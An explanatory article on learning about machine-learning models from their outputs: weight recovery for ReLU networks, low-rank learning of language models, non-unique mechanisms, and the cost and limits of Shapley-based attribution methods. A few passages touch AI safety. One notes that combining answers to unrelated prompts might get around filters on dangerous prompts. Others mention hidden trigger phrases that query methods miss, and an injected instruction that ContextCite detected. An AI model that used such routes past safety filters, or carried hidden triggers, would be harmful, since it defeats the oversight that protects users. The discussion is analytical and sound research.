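An investigator who knows a network's architecture can sometimes work out its weights from its outputs alone. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to do this for networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

The network *f*(*x*) = 3 × ReLU(*x* − 2) has one input and one neuron. Its output is 0 until *x* reaches 2 and then rises by 3 for each unit of *x*. An investigator who knows the form of the network can find the bend at 2 and the slope of 3 with a few queries, but can't distinguish the network from 1.5 × ReLU(2*x* − 4), which gives the same output for every *x*. In any ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the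 function unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. Rolnick and Körding aim to recover the weights apart from these two ambiguities.

In a network with many inputs, each neuron switches on or off at a boundary in the space of possible inputs. The output changes in a straight line between boundaries and bends when it crosses one. The method uses these bends:

1. Query the network along long straight lines and narrow down the points where the slope changes.
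2. Query around each of these points to work out the direction of the boundary there.
3. Check whether the boundary continues straight far from that point. If it does, it belongs to a neuron in the first layer, and its equation gives that neuron's weights up to a constant.
4. Follow the other boundaries to where they cross those of neurons already found. A boundary bends at such a crossing if its neuron is in a later layer, and the amount of bending gives the weight between the two neurons.

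Rolnick and Körding prove that queries can determine almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet two conditions. Every neuron's boundary, the set of inputs where it switches on or off, must show up as a change in the output, and the boundaries of any two connected neurons must cross somewhere. If one neuron is active only when another is off, for example, the weight between them may never affect the output, in which case no query could reveal it.

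For the first layer, the number of queries should grow roughly as the number of inputs, times the total number of neurons, times the logarithm of the number of neurons in that layer. If all the layers are equally wide, this is only slightly more than the number of weights to recover. In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers very accurately, including networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixel values. It also recovered most of the second layer in two-layer networks. These networks were small, with only 10 neurons in every layer except the one under study.

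The method depends on exact outputs, and Rolnick and Körding note that a designer could defeat it by adding noise. It is even harder to apply to language models, because their inputs are words instead of adjustable numbers, and a transformer's attention steps are smooth, so its neurons don't divide the inputs into regions with straight-line outputs.

Even so, queries reveal much of the network's mechanism as well as its function. The investigator doesn't need to know in advance how many layers or neurons the network has, because the boundaries between the straight pieces of its function show that too. But the investigator does need to know already that the model is a fully connected ReLU network, because a program that stored the straight pieces and looked up the right one would give the same outputs without having any neurons. Even after recovering all the weights, the investigator still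 has to interpret them.

### Learning a language model from its outputs

The most relevant recent results for language models rely on a pattern in the outputs instead of knowledge of the architecture. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) consider a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation. Each entry is roughly the logarithm of the model's probability of giving that continuation after that prompt. The table has *rank d* if *d* well-chosen rows are enough to produce every other row as a weighted sum. If it had rank 100, for example, an investigator with the right 100 rows and the right weights could predict how the model would continue any other prompt.

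Golowich and colleagues took parts of this table from a range of open language models, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. A low-rank table approximated each part well, and the approximation stayed about as good as the sample grew. This low-rank pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged early. They also continued a prompt coherently by querying the model only on unrelated or nonsensical prompts and combining the results. They warn that such a method might get around filters that block dangerous prompts.

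This supports the claim that queries can help with any architecture. Golowich and colleagues call their approach architecture-agnostic because it treats a model only as a source of probabilities for text. Given a new kind of language model, investigators could measure the rank of parts of its table without knowing how the model worked. They would still need some structure to narrow the hypotheses, but they could look for it in the outputs.

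In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) use the pattern to learn a whole model. They point out that reading text the model has written is not enough, because even a table of rank 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity. In this problem, the model takes a string of bits and outputs whether a secret selection of them contains an odd number of ones, but the answer is sometimes wrong. Researchers widely believe that nobody can efficiently find the selection from random examples, but an investigator who can choose the inputs can find it easily by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the probability of "odd" changes.

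Their algorithm therefore uses queries that return the probabilities of the next token, which many companies' interfaces provide. In outline, it works like this:

1. Choose some basic prompts and some test continuations, and query the model on their combinations.
2. To predict what follows any other text, find a weighted sum of the basic prompts that fits the text so far on the test continuations.
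3. Sample new text from the model and check the predictions against it. If they fail, add the continuation on which they failed to the tests and start again.

Each failure means that the existing tests missed a direction in which the rows of the table can vary. A table of rank *d* has only *d* such directions, so the number of failures at each position in the text is roughly proportional to *d*. The sampling in the third step replaces Angluin's question about whether a guess is right. Golowich and colleagues prove that, if the table is close enough to low rank, the time and the number of queries grow only polynomially in quantities such as the rank and the length of the text.

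The theorem does not yet cover the models that were measured. It requires the approximation error to fall as 1/*d*<sup>*C*</sup>, where *d* is the rank and *C* is some sufficiently large constant. In OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error fell as about 1/*d*<sup>0.1</sup>. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a model of rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. The learned model wrote readable but slightly odd sentences.

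The guarantee is again about typical text, because it compares what the copy and the original generate on their own. A secret trigger phrase that the original would almost never generate on its own hardly affects this comparison, so the copy could be very accurate by this measure and still lack the dangerous behaviour that the phrase triggers. A copy made of thousands of weighted prompts also doesn't explain the original, because someone would still have to make sense of the copy.

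### The same outputs from different mechanisms

The clock and pizza networks differ in their scores as well as their mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks whose mechanisms differ but whose output probabilities match. One is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another, and the other is a chain that passes the signal along a single path. Both are slightly random, but if one sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, each output is equally likely in both networks, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. He, Wu and colleagues also prove that, for any delay, every recurrent network has a counterpart without feedback that matches it in this way.

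Recording one internal unit is enough to separate the two networks. On average, it takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one, or about four trials if the investigator records all four units. He and colleagues derive a general limit from the same idea. To establish a claim about a mechanism with an error rate of α, an investigator needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / *D*

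trials, where *D* is the information that each trial provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. In this example, the single unit provides about 0.18 units of information per trial, and ln 20 is about 3, which gives the 17 trials. The outputs provide none, so the number of trials is infinite.

Observing only part of a network can also leave its properties undetermined. He and colleagues were measuring *integrated information*, which depends on how strongly a system's parts act together. When they left one of a network's four units unrecorded, networks whose values differed by up to 1.13 bits produced exactly the same data. The largest possible value for such a network is 1.21 bits, so the recordings barely narrowed down the value. In a network with two hidden units, longer recordings didn't help, but setting one of those units to a chosen value did.

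These networks were built to be hard to distinguish, but ordinary training also produces different mechanisms. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to determine whether a string contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 were always right. They then looked for the smallest group of units in each network that carried the answer, by replacing some units' values with those from another string and checking whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

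### Whether looking inside gives a single answer

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether full access to a network always reveals one true mechanism, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

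Researchers who study mechanisms often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then try to interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and many consistent interpretations of each circuit. They also started from two algorithms and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

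It is hard to know how far this applies to larger models. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so few tests can expose a false explanation. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that an explanation could use. Some of the explanations may also be compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. A network may also contain backup parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) mentions an earlier study of a transformer in which backup attention heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones. If either set of heads can do the job, an explanation that names only one set is incomplete, but what it says about that set may be true.

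The choice of baseline, which affects occlusion and Shapley values, also matters inside a model. To test whether a neuron is necessary, researchers can set it to zero or to the value it takes on another input. In an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the results of these two methods disagreed completely for the same neurons. A neuron may rarely be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can cause damage that has little to do with its usual function.

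Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One option is to require only that it predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. An engineer who wants to repair a network can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of the repair. They suggest stricter criteria or several kinds of test for people who think understanding requires a single explanation.

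Investigators can also make narrower claims. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues wrote down 223 claims about circuits in advance, forecast how many trials each would take, and established 220 of the claims. A typical claim was that some group of at most two attention heads carries the answer to a question. Such a claim can be certain even if several different pairs of heads would satisfy it. It is much weaker than an explanation of how the model works, but Méloux and colleagues' results are a good reason to keep claims modest.

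People who look inside a model also rely on a hypothesis class. They decide which algorithms to consider and what counts as a match, and their evidence may not single out one candidate. Unlike people who only query the model, they can tell apart some mechanisms that give identical outputs.

### When the mechanism matters

For many purposes, a difference in mechanism that never affects the output doesn't matter. If two loan models make the same decision for every possible applicant, an applicant has no reason to prefer one over the other. Counterfactual explanations and Shapley values would also be the same for both.

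Two models that return the same score for every applicant could still differ in ways that might matter to a regulator. One might use home addresses to estimate each applicant's ethnicity and then lower the scores of some groups, while the other has only learned a number for each address. Queries would show that both disadvantage the same people, which would be enough for some laws. But someone who had to decide whether a model uses ethnicity itself, or who wanted to remove the step that estimates it, would need to look inside the model.

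Some questions are about the mechanism itself. He and colleagues give the example of machine consciousness, since several scientific theories connect experience with a particular internal organisation. Behaviour is poor evidence here, because a model trained on human writing will reproduce the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. These theories may be wrong, and integrated information theory in particular is very controversial.

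Most often, though, the mechanism matters because nobody has seen all the outputs. Opening a 20-bit lock may take 1,048,575 attempts with queries alone. Someone who can read a list of the lock's 22 states and where each symbol leads can find the code in 20 steps by tracing the path to the accepting state. A neural network's weights are much harder to read than this list, so an investigator who has all of them may still not find a secret trigger.

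## What explanations from queries cost to compute

Querying a model doesn't change it, so its accuracy stays the same. Explaining it this way requires extra runs, and when there are too many possible inputs to try, the explanation will have some error.

The number of runs needed to compute Shapley values can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Shapley values average an input's effect over every order in which inputs can be added, which requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. In general, a model with *n* inputs therefore needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> queries, as *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) explains. At a thousand queries a second, a model with 20 inputs (1,048,576 subsets) would take about 17 minutes, and one with 40 inputs would take about 35 years. A prompt of 1,000 words has about 10<sup>301</sup>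 subsets. Lauziere and colleagues could run all 8,192 versions of their "3+2=" prompt because it had only ten worked examples. With twenty, they would have needed 8.4 million runs.

These figures assume a single baseline. If the investigator represents missing inputs by averaging over 100 real records, each subset costs 100 queries.

### Estimating Shapley values from a sample

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the weights of the best linear fit to the outputs on all subsets, provided that each subset counts by the right amount. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits the same linear model to a random sample of subsets. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the procedure:

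1. Query the model with every input present and with every input absent.
2. Draw *m* random subsets. The chance of drawing a subset is proportional to its weight in the full fit, so nearly empty and nearly full subsets come up most often. With 20 inputs, the program is about five times as likely to draw a subset of one input as a subset of ten.
3. Query the model on each subset *S*<sub>*i*</sub> and find the values φ<sub>*j*</sub> that minimise

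(1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ( *f*(∅) + Σ<sub>*j* in *S*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub> − *f*(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>) )²,

where *f*(∅) is the output with every input absent. The φ<sub>*j*</sub> must add up to the difference between the two outputs from the first step.

Another random sample would give slightly different values. Covert and Lee prove that, for a modified version of KernelSHAP, the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/*m*. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many queries, and an extra decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many. The original version is harder to analyse but seems to work better. When Covert and Lee used it 250 times to explain one prediction about a person's income, nearly all of the error came from the random choice of subsets, and this error was smaller than with the modified version. They also show how to estimate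 the remaining error during a run, so that the program can stop once the error is small enough.

Estimates become much more accurate when the program queries each subset it draws together with its complement, the inputs that the subset lacks. For example, in the credit score 2*a* + *bc*, where *a* is a home, *b* a job and *c* a bank account, an applicant with all three scores 3. If the program queries only {*a*} and {*b*}, it gets 2 and 0. It then gives 2 to the home, 0 to the job and the remaining 1 to the bank account, because it never tried the job and the account together. The complements {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*} score 1 and 2, and including them changes the best fit to 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. The job adds 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added last, and its Shapley value is the average.

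*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that pairing gives exact Shapley values whenever inputs interact at most two at a time. For such a model with 20 inputs, 40 well-chosen queries are enough. Determining the whole model would take 211, so an investigator can learn its Shapley values while much about the model remains unknown.

Musco and Witter prove that, for any model with *n* inputs, a number of queries roughly proportional to *n* log *n* is enough to find values that fit the outputs almost as well as the true Shapley values. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a subset size at random and then a random subset of that size. In their tests it had about half the error of the standard KernelSHAP software. The guarantee covers only the overall fit, so a small value estimated from a sample may even have the wrong sign. Musco and Witter also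 show that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard, which means that researchers believe no fast method can do it for every model.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing helps so much. Any model's output on subsets is the sum of two parts, one that is the same for a subset and its complement, and one that switches sign between them. The first part has no effect on Shapley values, and pairing separates it from the second. Their method, OddSHAP, fits only the second part. On health survey data with 79 inputs, its mean squared error after 5,864 queries was about 0.00006, compared with 0.0006 for Leverage SHAP and 0.0035 for averaging over random orders. OddSHAP did best overall on eight datasets, though an earlier method slightly beat it on a language model with 14 inputs.

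### Reading the values off a tree

An investigator who can see inside the model can sometimes avoid sampling altogether. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. It works because most differences between subsets don't matter to a tree. An applicant reaches a particular endpoint of the tree only if certain inputs are present and certain others are absent. Suppose an endpoint with value *c* requires *r* inputs to be present and *l* to be absent. Each of the *r* inputs then receives

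*c* × (*r* − 1)! *l*! / (*r* + *l*)!,

each of the *l* inputs receives

−*c* × *r*! (*l* − 1)! / (*r* + *l*)!,

and every other input receives zero. The fractions are the shares of orders in which adding that input completes or breaks the endpoint's conditions. The program adds up these amounts over all the endpoints of all the trees.

Two small trees can represent the credit score. One adds 2 points for a home, and the other adds 1 point at an endpoint that requires both a job and a bank account. At that endpoint, *r* = 2 and *l* = 0, so the job and the bank account each receive 1!/2! = 0.5. The program gets the correct values without going through the eight subsets.

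*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one baseline, the time per input is proportional to the number of endpoints in the model's trees. A model with 100 inputs and 1,000 trees of 32 endpoints each would take around 3.2 million simple steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Trying every subset of the inputs would take about 10<sup>30</sup> queries.

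This saves an enormous amount of computation, but TreeSHAP needs the splits and endpoint values of the particular model, so knowing only that the model consists of trees isn't enough. It is a white-box method that computes the same numbers KernelSHAP estimates from queries. Fumagalli and colleagues list similar exact methods for linear models, nearest-neighbour models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

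Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a simple, readable model. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that computing them can be intractable for logistic regression, even if the inputs are independent. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The Shapley values for one person add up to the model's output for that person minus its average output, so anyone who can compute them all can also compute the average. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, that average covers 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, and because of the curve, no known shortcut works for all weights.

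The problem disappears if the investigator explains the logarithm of the odds, which is the total before the curve is applied. Each input's Shapley value is then its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value for that input and the average. Someone who can read the weights may not want Shapley values at all. But if a company wants the same kind of explanation for every model, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommended, a readable model could take as much computation to explain as an unreadable one.

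### Methods for long prompts

Methods for long prompts rely on the assumption that most of the text barely affects any one answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed random sets of sentences from documents given to a language model and measured how likely the model still was to produce its original statement. They then fitted a linear model with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

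In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while occlusion would have needed 99. An ordinary linear fit can't find 98 weights from 32 numbers, but 32 were enough here because two sentences accounted for most of the response and nearly all the other weights were close to zero. If exactly one sentence mattered, each query that removed a random half of the text would rule out about half the remaining candidates, so about seven queries would find it.

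Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 queries per explanation, it did at least as well as occlusion and several other simple methods, and it improved with more queries. When an instruction they had hidden in the documents took control of the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

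SPEX, the method that found the words behind GPT-4o mini's trolley mistake, can represent combinations such as "never fails", which a linear model can't. It selects deletions so that each important combination produces a distinctive pattern of rises and falls in the outputs. It then identifies the combination from that pattern using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering digital messages from noisy signals.

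SPEX takes many more queries than ContextCite. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues used 21,504 queries for prompts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for prompts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. The number grows slowly with length, but for prompts of up to 14 words, trying every subset would take fewer queries. They tested each explanation on 10,000 new random deletions per prompt. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX accounted for almost all of the variation in the model's output, compared with 83% for LIME. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX accounted for 71% and LIME for 59%.

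KernelSHAP did worse on the longest reviews than always guessing the average output would have. Its values may still have been correct, because Shapley values are supposed to add up to the output for the full text, and their definition doesn't ensure that they predict the output well when half the words are missing.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by also assuming that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. In film reviews and captioned images, removing one word or image patch from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs and reads the combinations off the trees. Trees suit this assumption because they build up a combination one input at a time. Fitting the trees also takes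 time, so the whole procedure was only three to five times faster than SPEX.

Butler and colleagues also simulated a case where the assumption fails. They built functions from ten combinations of five inputs each, and no smaller combination had any effect. The trees did poorly on these functions.

In 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which makes such assumptions less risky. It also fits trees to the model's outputs and computes exact Shapley values for the trees. It then estimates the values for the difference between the model and the trees, and adds the two sets of values. They can be added because the Shapley values for a sum of two functions equal the sum of their separate Shapley values. If the trees imitate the model badly, the estimate needs more queries, but it still approaches the right answer.

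ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and it can handle more than 1,000 inputs. The correction reliably improves scores for single inputs, but for combinations it can add more error than it removes once there are more than about 30 inputs, unless the investigator makes a very large number of queries. Someone looking for combinations in a long prompt therefore usually has to rely on the trees' estimates without the correction.

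### Sparsity as a hypothesis about the function

The assumption that few words or combinations matter is called *sparsity*. It narrows the hypothesis class, as knowledge of the architecture can. But sparsity, like the low-rank pattern that Golowich and colleagues found, is a property of the function that the model computes, so investigators can look for it in the outputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the interactions measured in language models were close to zero.

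A sparsity assumption can therefore replace knowledge of the architecture when a prompt is long. Without some such assumption, even 43,008 queries would be a negligible fraction of the 10<sup>301</sup> possible for a 1,000-word prompt.

Testing an explanation on random deletions can miss exceptions. Suppose a prompt contains a ten-word phrase that affects the answer only when all ten words are present. Deleting a random half of the prompt leaves the whole phrase intact about once in a thousand tries, so an explanation that ignored the phrase would still score well. Occlusion would find the phrase easily, because removing any one of its words would change the answer. None of these methods would find a trigger phrase that isn't in the prompt, since they only remove text.

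### The bill for a 1,000-word prompt

Suppose a company charges $1 for every million words that its model reads, and returns the probability of a given response. One query with a 1,000-word prompt then costs a tenth of a cent. The table assumes that placeholders replace deleted words, so every query is equally long, and that ProxySPEX's tenfold saving still holds for prompts of this length.

| Method | What it scores | Queries | Cost |
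|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences | 32 | 3 cents |
| Occlusion | Words | 1,001 | $1 |
| ProxySPEX | Words and combinations | About 4,300 | $4.30 |
| SPEX | Words and combinations | 43,008 | $43 |
| Exact Shapley values | Words | About 10<sup>301</sup> | Out of reach |

$43 is very little to pay for a SPEX explanation of one disputed medical or legal decision. Explaining 10,000 answers a day would cost about $430,000 a day with SPEX and about $320 with ContextCite, while reading the original prompts would cost $10.

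Explanations take more computation if the model returns only text. An investigator then has to estimate the probability of an answer by asking repeatedly. Getting a typical error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 answers, which would multiply every cost in the table by 100. The model also has to write each answer. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) considers more than 500 written answers per explanation prohibitively expensive, and instead studies a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options without writing anything. An explanation based on 512 queries to such a model took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds.

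An investigator who wants to know about a model's general habits can run one set of queries instead of a separate set to explain each answer. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives affected five language models' answers to 285 questions. With 200 subsets of adjectives per question, the main experiment took 57,000 queries per model, and follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million. Two subsets per adjective is a small sample for each question, and the paper claims only that it was enough to detect the largest effects.

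## Whether explanations from changed inputs are true of the model

More queries bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but even the exact value can mislead. For example, someone could wrongly conclude from it that a higher income would help an applicant. This problem differs from Rudin's objection that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

### What an attribution leaves open

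Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about every feature attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if it has what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, meaning that the attributions φ<sub>*j*</sub> add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline:

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)],

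where *X* is a random draw from the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution is the one its own function would get alone. Shapley values have both properties in their usual form, which fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones that remain. So do *integrated gradients*, a white-box method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

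Suppose a model has one input, with *f*(*x*) = *x*, the current input is 0, and the baseline is spread evenly from −1 to 1. The output and the average output are both 0, so by completeness the attribution is 0. The attribution is also 0 for *f*(*x*) = −*x* and for a model that always returns 0. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether raising *x* would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

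Changing the first model only far from the current input can change the attribution. If the model equals *x* up to 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −15, it behaves exactly as before near 0, but its average output is now −1, so the attribution becomes 1. With a slope of 17 beyond 0.5, the attribution would be −1. A model that falls near 0 can also get an attribution of 1, if it equals −*x* up to 0.5 and then has a slope of −17.

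The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input moves within some range around its current value. They may use any rule that depends only on the attributions. Let *p* be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model and *q* its chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For any complete and linear method,

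*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves this, with *p* = *q* = ½. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

The theorem assumes that the input can take values outside the range in question and that some of the baseline lies there. A single training record outside the range is usually enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in either way within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and Shapley values do reveal the slopes of a linear model.

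The proof works like the example. For any behaviour near the current input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting its slope further from the input until its average output gives that attribution. A model that rises near the input can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there, and a rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both.

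The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, such as income, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. It doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. It also describes the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. But attributions can be misleading even for simple models. With the same baseline, *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* has an attribution of −1/3 at *x* = 1, although its output is rising there. For random curves of a similar form and suitable baselines, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

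The size of an attribution can be misleading too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. Every input then gets the same Shapley value. If two inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. But adding 1 to the first input would raise the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10.

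People do make the inferences that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### Attributions for trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem occurs with trained networks, using eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained each network's outputs for 20 test examples. For each feature they examined, they asked whether raising or lowering it would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by querying the network on 20 copies of the example, with the feature moved by up to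 10% of its range in either direction.

Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, LIME and two methods based on gradients near the input did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel and the software estimated Shapley values by blocking out groups of pixels. The results for tables are more worrying, since people often use Shapley values for this kind of data.

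For the tables, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 500 subsets of the inputs and 100 background records. If they combined each subset with each record, this took 50,000 runs per example, and the resulting values still did not answer the question. Finding the true answers for ten features took only 200 runs.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), another well-known set of tests, tested methods that use gradients. These are white-box methods, so the results are not evidence against explanations that come from queries alone. The impossibility theorem does apply to some of those explanations, because an investigator can estimate the usual form of Shapley values using only queries.

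### Asking a definite question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find out. Their theorem is therefore an argument against certain ways of summarizing the results, not against querying itself.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether moving one input by up to δ can ever change the output by at least ε. They pick *n* values at random within that range and check whether the output changes. This test never reports an effect that isn't there. Its chance of finding a real one is at least

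1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and *L* is 1, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five queries have a 92% chance. Testing ten inputs together is much harder, because the chance per query falls to 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to find the effect more than 90% of the time.

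Like sparsity, the limit *L* is a property of the function that the investigator has to know or assume. Without it, the output could jump and return between any two of the values they tried. Knowing *L* would not fix the problem with Shapley values, because the theorem still holds for models with limited slopes.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, also begin with a definite question: is the model's output unusually high compared with what it would be if plausible alternatives replaced this part of the input? Their main procedure is:

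1. Replace the part with *K* random alternatives that fit the rest of the input, and query the model on each version.
2. Count how many versions score at least as high as the original. Add 1 to this count and divide by *K* + 1. If none of 99 versions scores as high, the result is 0.01.
3. Repeat this for the other parts, and use a standard statistical correction to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the parts reported as important.

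Generating thousands of realistic alternatives for a photograph takes too long, so for images Burns and colleagues use a faster version with one replacement per part and a weaker guarantee. In one photograph of two impala, a classifier gave the label "impala" a probability of 0.904. LIME highlighted only the animal on the left. Replacing that animal with plausible background lowered the probability to 0.898, while replacing the one on the right lowered it to 0.307. This is a single example that they chose, but it is clear because anyone can look at the altered photographs and see how the model's output changed.

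### Inputs the model has never met

Burns and colleagues use plausible replacements because models can behave strangely on inputs unlike those in their training data. A photograph with a grey square over a dog's head, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything the model was trained on. The change in the output then depends partly on what the missing piece contributed and partly on how the model extrapolates. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch (2019), who found that methods that shuffle a column of data can be highly misleading for this reason.

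The effect can be large even in a tiny model. Suppose a bank records home ownership twice, once from the applicant's form and once from the land registry. The two entries always agree, and half of all applicants own homes. Three models all give homeowners a score of 1 and everyone else 0, but they treat mismatched entries differently. The last two columns show the Shapley values for a homeowner when the investigator fills in absent entries from random records.

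| Model | Score if only the form says yes | Score if only the registry says yes | Value for the form | Value for the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the form | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reads the registry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Behaves oddly on mismatches | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |

Each real applicant gets the same score from all three models. The negative value in the last row comes entirely from a score of 5 that no applicant will receive.

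One remedy is to fill in an absent entry only with values that fit the entries still present. If the form entry is yes, the registry entry must be yes too. The form and the registry then get 0.25 each in all three models, but this gives the registry credit even in a model that never uses it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example like this to argue that investigators should fill in absent inputs without regard to the ones they keep. In their view, an explanation should describe what the program does when someone sets some of its inputs. The program accepts mismatched entries even if they never occur in the world, so its response to them is a fact about the program.

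Kumar and colleagues think both choices have serious faults. Filling in absent inputs independently produces unnatural records, while filling them in realistically requires a statistical model of how all the inputs are related, which is hard to build. Realistic filling also makes the results depend on how the bank organises its data. Suppose a loan requires both owning a home and having a job, half of all applicants own a home, half have a job, and the two are independent. For an applicant who has both, the job's value is 0.375 if the bank records home ownership once, but 0.417 if the bank records home ownership twice.

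The choice should probably depend on the question. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a clerk mistyped one entry on a form should change that entry alone. Someone who suspects a bank of using home addresses as a proxy for ethnicity should keep related facts together, because the concern is about patterns among real applicants. *Null importance* (2026) draws a similar distinction between whether setting a feature to a different value changes the response and whether the feature is associated with the response or helps to predict it. A feature can be unimportant in one sense and important in another, so an explanation that gives a number without specifying the sense is incomplete, even if the number is right.

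With text, the result of a test also depends on how the investigator removes words. Delaunay tested a small language model that judges how two sentences are logically related. Deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.20 for random words. Replacing the words with a placeholder symbol lowered it by 0.58 and 0.30, respectively. The placeholder seems to disturb the model even when it replaces a word that hardly matters, which makes important words harder to identify.

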